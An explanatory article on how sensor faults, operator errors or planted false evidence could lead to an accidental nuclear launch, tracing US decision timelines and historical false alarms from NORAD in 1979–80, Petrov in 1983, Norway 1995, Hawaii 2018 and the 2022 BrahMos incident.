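# How AI Errors and False Information Could Trigger a Nuclear Crisis by Accident

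## How does a warning become a decision to launch nuclear weapons?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one nuclear-armed state treats the use of nuclear weapons as a real possibility. Someone may start such a crisis on purpose, but it could also start from an error, if a sensor, a computer or an operator reports an attack that is not happening, or from a lie, if an outsider plants false evidence where one side's leaders will believe it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both errors and lies because armed forces are considering using it to handle warning data and because it makes evidence easier to fabricate. Public accounts give a fairly exact timeline for one way an error could lead to nuclear war, an American launch in response to a false missile warning. The first launch would come 20 to 30 minutes after the first signal, and the president would have between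 two and twelve of those minutes to decide.

Strategists define strategic stability as a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Accidental use, one of the ways they think nuclear use could come about, is a launch that no authorised leader chose, caused by a technical fault or an unauthorised act. For example, a missile crew might mistake a drill for a real order and fire. Part of this sequence has already occurred, according to Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command who co-founded the disarmament group Global Zero. His *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) mentions an exercise in which US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

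Inadvertent escalation happens when someone deliberately takes a step that makes a conflict worse in a way they did not intend, often because they believe something false. A president who launches nuclear weapons at Russia because of a false warning has escalated inadvertently. Many writers would call this "accidental nuclear war", even though the president chose to launch. In deliberate use, the leader understands the situation and wants the result, as when a state that is losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to force the other side to stop.

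### From the satellite to the silo

The people, sensors, computers and links that carry a warning up and an order down go by the name of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American version comprises some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by an estimate that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats. Blair traced a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) through it minute by minute:

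| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
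| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, aim and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

A false alarm, meaning a warning of an attack that is not happening, can end at the four-minute report, because nobody calls the president if the teams making the report have no confidence in the warning. Those teams work at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Software does part of the detecting and tracking, but people still interpret the data (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues,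 2019), a study that Congress required and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out, says the analysts look at the apparent size of the attack and ask whether the international situation makes one plausible.

The emergency conference is the next point at which the process can stop. It is held to compare several independent sources before anyone discusses a response. *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists report (Hays, 2026), describes early sessions that assess the warning data, later ones that coordinate a response as the evidence grows stronger, and a last one that oversees the order. If the evidence does not grow stronger, the later sessions need not happen. It is less clear how much of a check the advisers provide. Blair writes that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about ten other senior figures would join if they got on the line in time, but that some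 have failed to do so in exercises and real events. He adds that they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

Once the president has the assessment, only he can order a launch, so only he can halt the process. The Congressional Research Service states in a companion paper on launch authority that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but according to the same paper, doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The war plans travel with him in a briefcase called the "football", and the codes that identify him are on a card called the "biscuit".

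Many safeguards also apply after that point. Crews compare the message with sealed codes, two people must act together at each critical step, no single person knows enough to complete the procedure, and electronic locks keep most warheads unusable without the right code. These measures protect well against accidental use, but they establish that the order is genuine, so an order given in good faith on a false warning would pass all of them. After launch, almost no options remain. Commanders can recall a bomber, Hays notes, but nobody can disable an ICBM in flight.

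### How many minutes the president has

A missile launched from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Estimates vary on how much of that time the president would have to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives a maximum of twelve.

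Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ in large part because they measure different intervals. On Blair's timetable, the president has about seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the order, or eight to thirteen minutes from when staff first reach him. Lewis first subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and that the warning is not a false alarm, which leaves the president little time. All of these estimates are reconstructed from procedure, and no president has ever had to make the decision with missiles in the air.

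In a submarine attack, warheads with a 15-minute flight would land about two minutes before the president's order, which the timetable puts at minute 17. The president would have to decide with almost no deliberation, or the weapons would arrive first. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time, and Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

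Chambers and colleagues object to reading any such timetable as a fixed sequence that ends in a launch. In their account, officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, launching is only one possible outcome, and a president may take as long as he likes. This describes the rules correctly, but the fear of losing something by waiting creates the deadline.

### Launch on warning, and the alternative

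Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Lewis calls this "launch under attack", but Hays uses that phrase only for a launch after the first explosions. The main argument for having this option concerns missiles in silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off, but silos cannot move, so a state that sees warheads coming towards its silos must fire the missiles or risk losing them.

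Launch on warning requires a leader to act on sensor data alone. Half an hour after a false alarm, the absence of explosions would prove it false, but the leader has to decide before then. A technical fault that would otherwise have been an embarrassment could therefore cause a war. A state that knows it can absorb an attack and still retaliate loses much less by waiting for the evidence.

The United States can largely ride out an attack. Chambers and colleagues report that successive administrations have kept the ability to launch on warning, but their policy has been not to rely on it. If only a few ICBMs were under threat, hundreds would remain, along with the submarines, and there would be little reason to hurry. The pressure to launch becomes serious only if the warning shows a massive strike that looks likely to succeed. The Biden administration's 2022 policies confirmed that presidents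 need not depend on launching on warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. But Washington does not publish how it would respond, and Hays considers the ambiguity intentional.

Analysts have long disagreed about whether to keep the option. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted to remove it from the president's choices and rely on retaliation after an attack. Chambers and colleagues would keep it, because Russian planners have less reason to attack American missiles in their silos if they cannot be sure of destroying them before they launch. They consider a massive American launch when there is no threat at all extremely unlikely, because officials identified all past false warnings before any reached a presidential decision on nuclear use, and because even a president given a wrong assessment would seldom find a massive strike sensible.

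That record is somewhat reassuring, but part of the reassurance depends on the political context in which analysts read a warning. The Congressional Research Service reports the argument that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack in the current security environment. That argument is persuasive when tensions are low. During a war between nuclear-armed states, however, considering the context would make a false warning more credible, and Chambers and colleagues themselves see the greater risk of miscalculation in such a war.

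Both camps want a communications network that would survive an attack, whether or not the United States keeps launch on warning. Surviving submarines give the president more time to decide only if the president can still reach them. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published by the Arms Control Association, calls the vulnerability of American command and communications acute. Chambers and colleagues concede that a president who thought the network fragile might feel pressure to order a launch before it failed.

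### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical defence against false alarms is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physical principles must both detect an attack before it is confirmed. In the American system, these are usually satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars that bounce radio waves off the missile. Something that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor is unlikely to also produce a matching radar track in the right place ten minutes later. If the radars detect nothing, the warning should not be confirmed as an attack.

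One limit of the rule is timing. On Blair's schedule, the radar evidence arrives between minutes 10 and 15, after the president has been on the line for some time. Hays judges that a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president. The second sensor can therefore help prevent a mistaken launch decision, but its evidence comes too late to prevent the emergency conference and the anxiety and possible alert measures that go with it.

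Sensor coverage is also uneven. Hays notes that the United States has closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves less radar evidence to confirm or refute a warning of an attack from the south. In a conventional war, an enemy might already have damaged some sensors, and advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles are harder for the existing system to detect.

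Agreement between sensors also does not show why a missile was launched. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed ICBM about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, according to the US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Satellite and radar reports of such a missile would both have been correct. Other governments need advance notice to recognise such a launch as a test. Beijing had notified the United States and several other governments, but not Japan or the Philippines.

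A single American system then combines the satellite and radar reports into one assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The sensors are independent up to that point, but a fault or intrusion beyond it could in principle show operators two sources in agreement when neither had detected anything.

### Warning and alert in other states

The United States publishes far more about its procedures than any rival does, so comparisons rest on uneven evidence. For example, much less is documented about how a Russian president would receive and judge a warning than about how an American president would. The best common measure is the number of weapons ready to launch. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2026 states kept between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.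 Both countries could therefore act on a warning within minutes.

The US Department of Defense believes that China probably made progress in 2024 towards "early warning counterstrike", its own version of launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert, which would give China its own form of dual phenomenology. The Pentagon also thinks that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for this role. China still says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is compatible with that policy in principle, because it is meant to answer an attack, but a launch on a false warning would be a first use.

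India and China used to keep most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. SIPRI now thinks both may occasionally deploy a small number of warheads on missiles. The National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) puts India's number at 12 out of about 190. According to ThePrint, SIPRI bases its view of India partly on missiles stored in sealed canisters and on submarine patrols. SIPRI does not list Pakistan, which has an estimated 170 warheads, among the states with warheads on alert.

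Storing warheads apart from missiles is important in South Asia because missiles between neighbours fly for only minutes, too short for anything like the American sequence from warning to decision. Separate storage has provided a delay, since a leader who receives a false warning cannot launch a nuclear strike until the warheads are fitted. Fitting warheads to missiles in advance removes that delay. Indian submarines, however, give the government less reason to fire early, because they can survive at sea.

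### Where an error can enter

Some errors arise inside the warning and decision system. A sensor misreads a natural event, as a Soviet satellite system did in 1983, or software fails, or an operator misjudges what is on the screen. These errors are unintentional, and the remedy is better equipment, better procedures and people who check.

An outsider who plants false information can study the checks and try to satisfy them. Chambers and colleagues mention the possibility that a third party might hack into the American warning system and insert a fictitious attack. But an outsider could influence an assessment without hacking the system, because assessments also draw on intelligence reports, messages from commanders and whatever else is available. Analysts also use the political situation to decide how seriously to take a signal. A convincing fake report that Russia had put its forces on alert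 could therefore change how the people at NORAD interpret an ambiguous plume of heat in the three minutes between its detection and their first report.

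## What went wrong in past false alarms, and what stopped them?

The false alarms on record in nuclear warning systems had innocent causes, among them test software, a failed chip, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. There is no public evidence that anyone has planted false signs of an attack in these systems. The American false alarms are the best documented, because in 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate a series of them.

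*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) showed that warnings were routine. Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, the Pentagon war room, a reserve war room in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and ICBMs. When a satellite detected a suspicious source of heat, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president.

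| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences averaged about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also reacted to natural heat sources. Officers also held a conference whenever someone repositioned a sensor. NORAD told the senators that a computer or communications link also sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of those failures before June 1980.

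Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning. In his memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom described hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The memo is among the documents accompanying *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), published by the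 National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

The other real objects were four missiles that Soviet submarine crews fired from near the Kuril Islands during training on 15 March 1980. One of them at first appeared to be heading towards North America. SAC changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post began to roll, according to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive. The conference ended after five minutes, once the officers established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka.

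More data showed that both of those alarms were false. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came instead from errors in the warning system's computers, while the sensors had detected nothing.

### NORAD, 9 November 1979

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), this alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulation passed into the live warning display. The U.S. Space Force describes the event as a scheduled test that was meant to use an offline backup system. The popular account, that someone at NORAD loaded the wrong tape, appeared at the time in press reports based on Pentagon briefings and has survived in memoirs. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes that account as a distortion.

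Nobody ever established how the data crossed over. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff that NORAD staff could not reproduce the exact failure of the device involved, a "message generator recorder". He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

The screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the pattern as a massive strike on the American command system and nuclear forces, the kind officers had trained to expect. Several command posts saw the same attack at once, but only because NORAD's computer was feeding all of them, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points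 out that this agreement made a local glitch seem unlikely.

At least ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and PBS reports that the launch centres for Minuteman ICBMs received a preliminary warning. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memo, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret and within two weeks of the event. He might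 not have counted a preliminary warning to missile crews as an alert measure, but the conflicting accounts of the bomber crews cannot both be right.

The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to state that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown put NORAD's response time at less than six minutes.

The false alarm ended because satellites and radars sent some of their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, bypassing NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers at both places noticed that the evidence a real attack would have produced was missing. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Dual phenomenology worked as its designers intended, but not fast enough to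 stop the fighters from taking off.

NORAD had seen the risk before the alarm. Its staff told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for testing software, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got the money for a new off-site test centre. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the cost at $16 million.

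Test data got through twice more before that centre opened. On 5 March 1980 the computer of a new radar on the West Coast classified a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia, following a wrong instruction from a colleague in the United States, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out simulated launches as real. Neither error caused any forces to move, according to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). A NORAD general was watching each test, and for the exercise on 6 March the participants had 72 hours' notice and kept a voice line open. The faults resembled November's. The main difference was that the people at the screens knew a test was in progress, which suggests that much of the alarm in November arose because they didn't know one was running.

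Moscow learned of the November alarm from the American press, if not earlier. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In a memo to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the letter the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had reason to worry and found his own government's complacency disturbing. Washington's eventual reply called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the fighters and the command aircraft taking off. If it had, these precautions against a nonexistent attack would have given Moscow evidence that the United States was preparing for war.

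### NORAD, May and June 1980

The next fault was in a small computer that packed NORAD's results into messages and sent them to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continuously sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and stayed blank. The officers there had no display of outgoing messages, so they could not see that NORAD was reporting a Soviet attack to the other command posts.

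The error first occurred on 28 May, when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and one in the reserve war room showed 9,000 for about as long. Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that officers took no action beyond a technical inquiry.

The alarm on 3 June began at about 2:26 in the morning and went on for half an hour. Brown's memo, the senators' report and a NORAD chronology, published as the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, together give the following sequence:

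| Minutes after the first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft, to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
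| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and they differed from post to post. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. SAC's officers had phoned NORAD early on and learned that it had no sign of any launch.

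The alert nevertheless continued, largely because of procedure. SAC's duty officer alerted the bomber force because his instructions required it on any indication of attack. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, a higher level of conference, to settle the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that step triggered further protective measures. Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.

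The best-known story about these alarms probably dates from 3 June 1980. Odom woke Brzezinski to tell him of about 250 missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account, following the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and so does the figure of 2,200, since the faulty chip was printing 2s.

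NORAD added a software trap to catch the error, then ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap failed to identify the fault. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles, and the reserve war room's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start engines, although everyone involved knew that the system had produced false numbers three days before. NORAD rejected the data after three and a half minutes, and the missile display conference ended within another minute, but the false numbers continued for ten more minutes and SAC stayed on alert until minute 17. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note written that day, says the incident stayed below that level.

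Officials disagreed about how long the alarms had lasted. Bartholomew (1980) put each at about three minutes in a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*. NORAD took roughly that long to reject the data on 6 June, but the SAC crews were in their aircraft for far longer.

The official explanation, a faulty chip, accounts well for most of the numbers displayed, but not obviously for 9,000 missiles or for 6. Brown reported in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. Specialists who examined the hardware still concluded that the chip was to blame.

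Whatever the exact fault was, the system's design had let a trivial failure look like an attack, and most of the repairs changed that design. NORAD changed the filler message so it no longer resembled an attack warning. Its engineers added a program that compared each outgoing message with the data used to produce it, and a display in the command post that showed what the other posts were receiving. An alarm now sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning went out. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

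### Soviet Union, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union published nothing about its false alarms, and the best-known one became public only in the 1990s. Much of what is known about it comes from the recollections of one man, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre for early-warning satellites south of Moscow.

The satellites had entered service the year before. They watched American missile fields at a shallow angle from very elongated orbits, so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against black space instead of the bright Earth. A satellite, the sun and high clouds over an American missile field lined up shortly after midnight, Moscow time. The clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor, and the computer classified the flashes as missile launches.

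Petrov saw a report of one ICBM and then of four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. A siren sounded, and the data went automatically to higher headquarters, where officers wanted Petrov to tell them whether to believe it. He could not have launched anything himself. His role corresponded to that of NORAD's warning teams.

Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said in interviews that he had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the new warning system, which he believed had gone into service too early, and the operators watching the satellite's optical picture could see no exhaust plumes. He admitted that he had not been sure, and at times put his confidence at no better than 50 percent. By his own account, he decided within minutes but knew he was right only about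 twenty minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

Soviet ground radars had detected no missiles when Petrov had to report, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm because missiles from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. He could not use a second sensor to check the warning, as the Americans had done within a minute in 1979. Political tensions were also high. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise whose danger historians still dispute, was six weeks away.

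Public accounts describe no change in the readiness of Soviet nuclear forces that night. Soviet engineers afterwards rewrote the software, and the country later put warning satellites in a second kind of orbit to view the same missile fields from a different angle.

Petrov thought his background had helped. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he said a colleague with purely military training might have passed the warning on as genuine, so the outcome may have depended on who was on duty.

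### Russia, 25 January 1995

In 1995 Russian early-warning radars detected a real rocket and tracked it correctly, but an administrative error had kept advance notice of the launch from reaching their crews. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the four-stage research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice stopped somewhere in Moscow.

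The radar crew on the Kola peninsula saw a large rocket climbing fast off the Norwegian coast. It was bigger than earlier research rockets from Andøya, and its early flight resembled that of a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single missile did not look like an all-out attack, but Russian planners had long feared that a war might open with one warhead exploding at high altitude to blind their radars. The small number of missiles was therefore less reassuring than it had been to Petrov.

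The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his Cheget, the Russian counterpart of the American nuclear "football". Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time. Accounts differ on whether any Russian forces raised their readiness, and some Russian specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow treated the event as an emergency.

By the usual account, radar data showed within about eight minutes of the launch that the rocket was heading north, away from Russian territory. It came down near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes. Relations between Moscow and Washington were good at the time, and no crisis gave the United States a motive to attack. Both facts made a surprise strike hard to believe, but the projected path settled the question.

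### Two recent errors by operators

The next two cases show what can happen when the person at the controls makes a mistake. Neither involved a fault in a nuclear warning system.

On 13 January 2018, at 8:07 a.m., Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning to mobile phones, radio and television across the state: "Ballistic missile threat inbound to Hawaii. Seek immediate shelter. This is not a drill." Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission reported that a supervisor had begun an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message. The recording included the word "exercise" several times but also the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer on duty said he had believed that an attack was under way. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. State officials had at first said that an employee pressed the wrong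 button.

The employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 was sure the attack was real, so the confirmation prompt did not stop him, and he could send the alert without anyone else's approval. The agency checked with the military within minutes and learned that there was no missile. But its staff had no prepared cancellation message, and the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, longer than an ICBM from North Korea would have needed to arrive. The armed forces had their own sensors and did not react. The state later required two people to send an alert and wrote a cancellation message in advance.

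The other case involved a real missile. On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, into Pakistan. It flew for roughly seven minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres from the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The launch was an unauthorised missile strike by one nuclear-armed state on the territory of another, though not an accidental use of nuclear arms, because India deploys the BrahMos as a conventional weapon.

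Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, and the government did not fire back. Pakistani officials complained that India had not told them immediately. India acknowledged the launch only two days later, when its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, an Indian air force inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the Indian government dismissed them. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in.

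The official explanation changed after the incidents in Hawaii and India, and after NORAD's alarm of November 1979. Officials first blamed a wrong button in Hawaii, a malfunction in India and a wrong tape at NORAD, and each of these explanations was simpler than the truth. During a crisis, a government affected by such an error would have only the first explanation, if it had any.

### Which safeguards depended on a person

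| Event | Cause | Evidence or circumstance that stopped it | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1979 | Radar took a falling rocket body for a missile | No second radar track; time of impact passed | Hold off a more urgent call |
| United States, November 1979 | Test data on live screens | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Compare NORAD's display with direct sensor data |
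| United States, June 1980 | Faulty chip | No sensor detections; inconsistent numbers | Reject the numbers and end the alert |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Too few missiles; no visible plumes | Report a false alarm without proof |
| Russia, 1995 | Notice did not reach radar crews | Path led away from Russia | Wait for the path to become clear |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Officer took a drill for an attack | Military sensors showed nothing | Call the military; write a correction |
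| India and Pakistan, 2022 | Crew error during maintenance | No warhead; no further missiles | Decide not to retaliate |

Brown concluded from the American cases that human safeguards worked. In talking points from June 1980, published by the National Security Archive, he saw no chance of "irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater likewise wrote that the electronic part of the system had failed and the human part had corrected it. GAO, however, thought the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and the disagreement about how dangerous these events were remains unresolved.

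Machines produced most of the evidence that ended the alarms, so it is too simple to say that machines failed and people were reliable. In November 1979, satellites were already collecting data that would have shown no missiles, but someone still had to check it and trust it over the screens showing an attack. Brown told Carter that in June 1980 the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false numbers, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. SAC's crews started their engines anyway, because the written procedure did not require the duty officer to compare the two. Later repairs made part of that comparison mandatory and automated another part.

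Throughout these false alarms, people had to judge whether an attack was plausible. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles, and officers at the Pentagon doubted a report of 220 ICBMs that had supposedly landed without anyone hearing an explosion. This takes some idea of what an enemy would sensibly do, and a willingness to trust that judgment when the computer reports high reliability. Researchers call the failure to do so automation bias. Checking plausibility also works best against random faults. The simulation that caused the November 1979 alarm was designed to look realistic, and the size of the attack gave officers no reason to doubt it.

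Political calm made a surprise attack hard to believe in 1995, but officers on duty cannot create it. It was missing in 1983, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had already soured relations by June 1980. The 1980 and 1983 alarms still ended, so calm was not essential. These cases are too few to show how officers would have read the same screens during a war.

People had spare minutes mostly because missiles need time to cross an ocean or the Arctic, but they decided how to use those minutes. On 3 June 1980, the officers stopped believing in the attack almost at once but took 32 minutes to close the conference about it. A real ICBM would have landed by then. In March 2022, the BrahMos missile landed in about seven minutes, and Pakistan's leaders could only decide whether to respond.

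## How close did the near misses come to war, and how likely is the next?

No leader is known to have ordered a nuclear launch because of a false warning. Specialists accept this but disagree about why. Some credit good safeguards and careful people, while others think the world has been lucky. To settle this, we would need to know what would have happened if the person who stopped each alarm had let it through.

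The theory behind the pessimistic view comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that occasional serious accidents are unavoidable in technologies that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added that every new safeguard brings new parts that can fail, and that secrecy keeps military organisations from learning from their accidents.

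The American alarms fit this theory well. NORAD sent filler messages to check that its lines were open, and in June 1980 a faulty chip turned them into reports of an attack. A Cold War rule about broken sensors could have had a similar effect. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that during a crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. The rule protected against an enemy who disabled the sensors before striking, but it also meant an ordinary breakdown could count as evidence of an attack.

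In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that none of the incidents had come close to catastrophe. Chatham House, a London research institute, drew the opposite lesson from declassified documents and interviews. It found that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

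When a duty officer rejects a false warning, that is evidence of a working safeguard only if most of his colleagues would have done the same. Otherwise, it was luck. One Soviet malfunction gives a rare measure of this. In the mid-1970s, about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that a single division obeyed and the rest recognised the order as an error. That is a good result unless a single mistake is enough to start a war.

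### If Petrov had passed the warning on

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks that Petrov judged correctly in 1983 but that writers have somewhat exaggerated the danger. The computer had apparently already sent its alarm up the chain to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. Three higher command centres could also have rejected the warning.

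If the General Staff had believed the warning, its duty officer would have set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. In Podvig's view, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command". This would have connected the Soviet launch system, which in peacetime could not physically carry an order to the missiles. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, and there would have been none because the five missiles did not exist.

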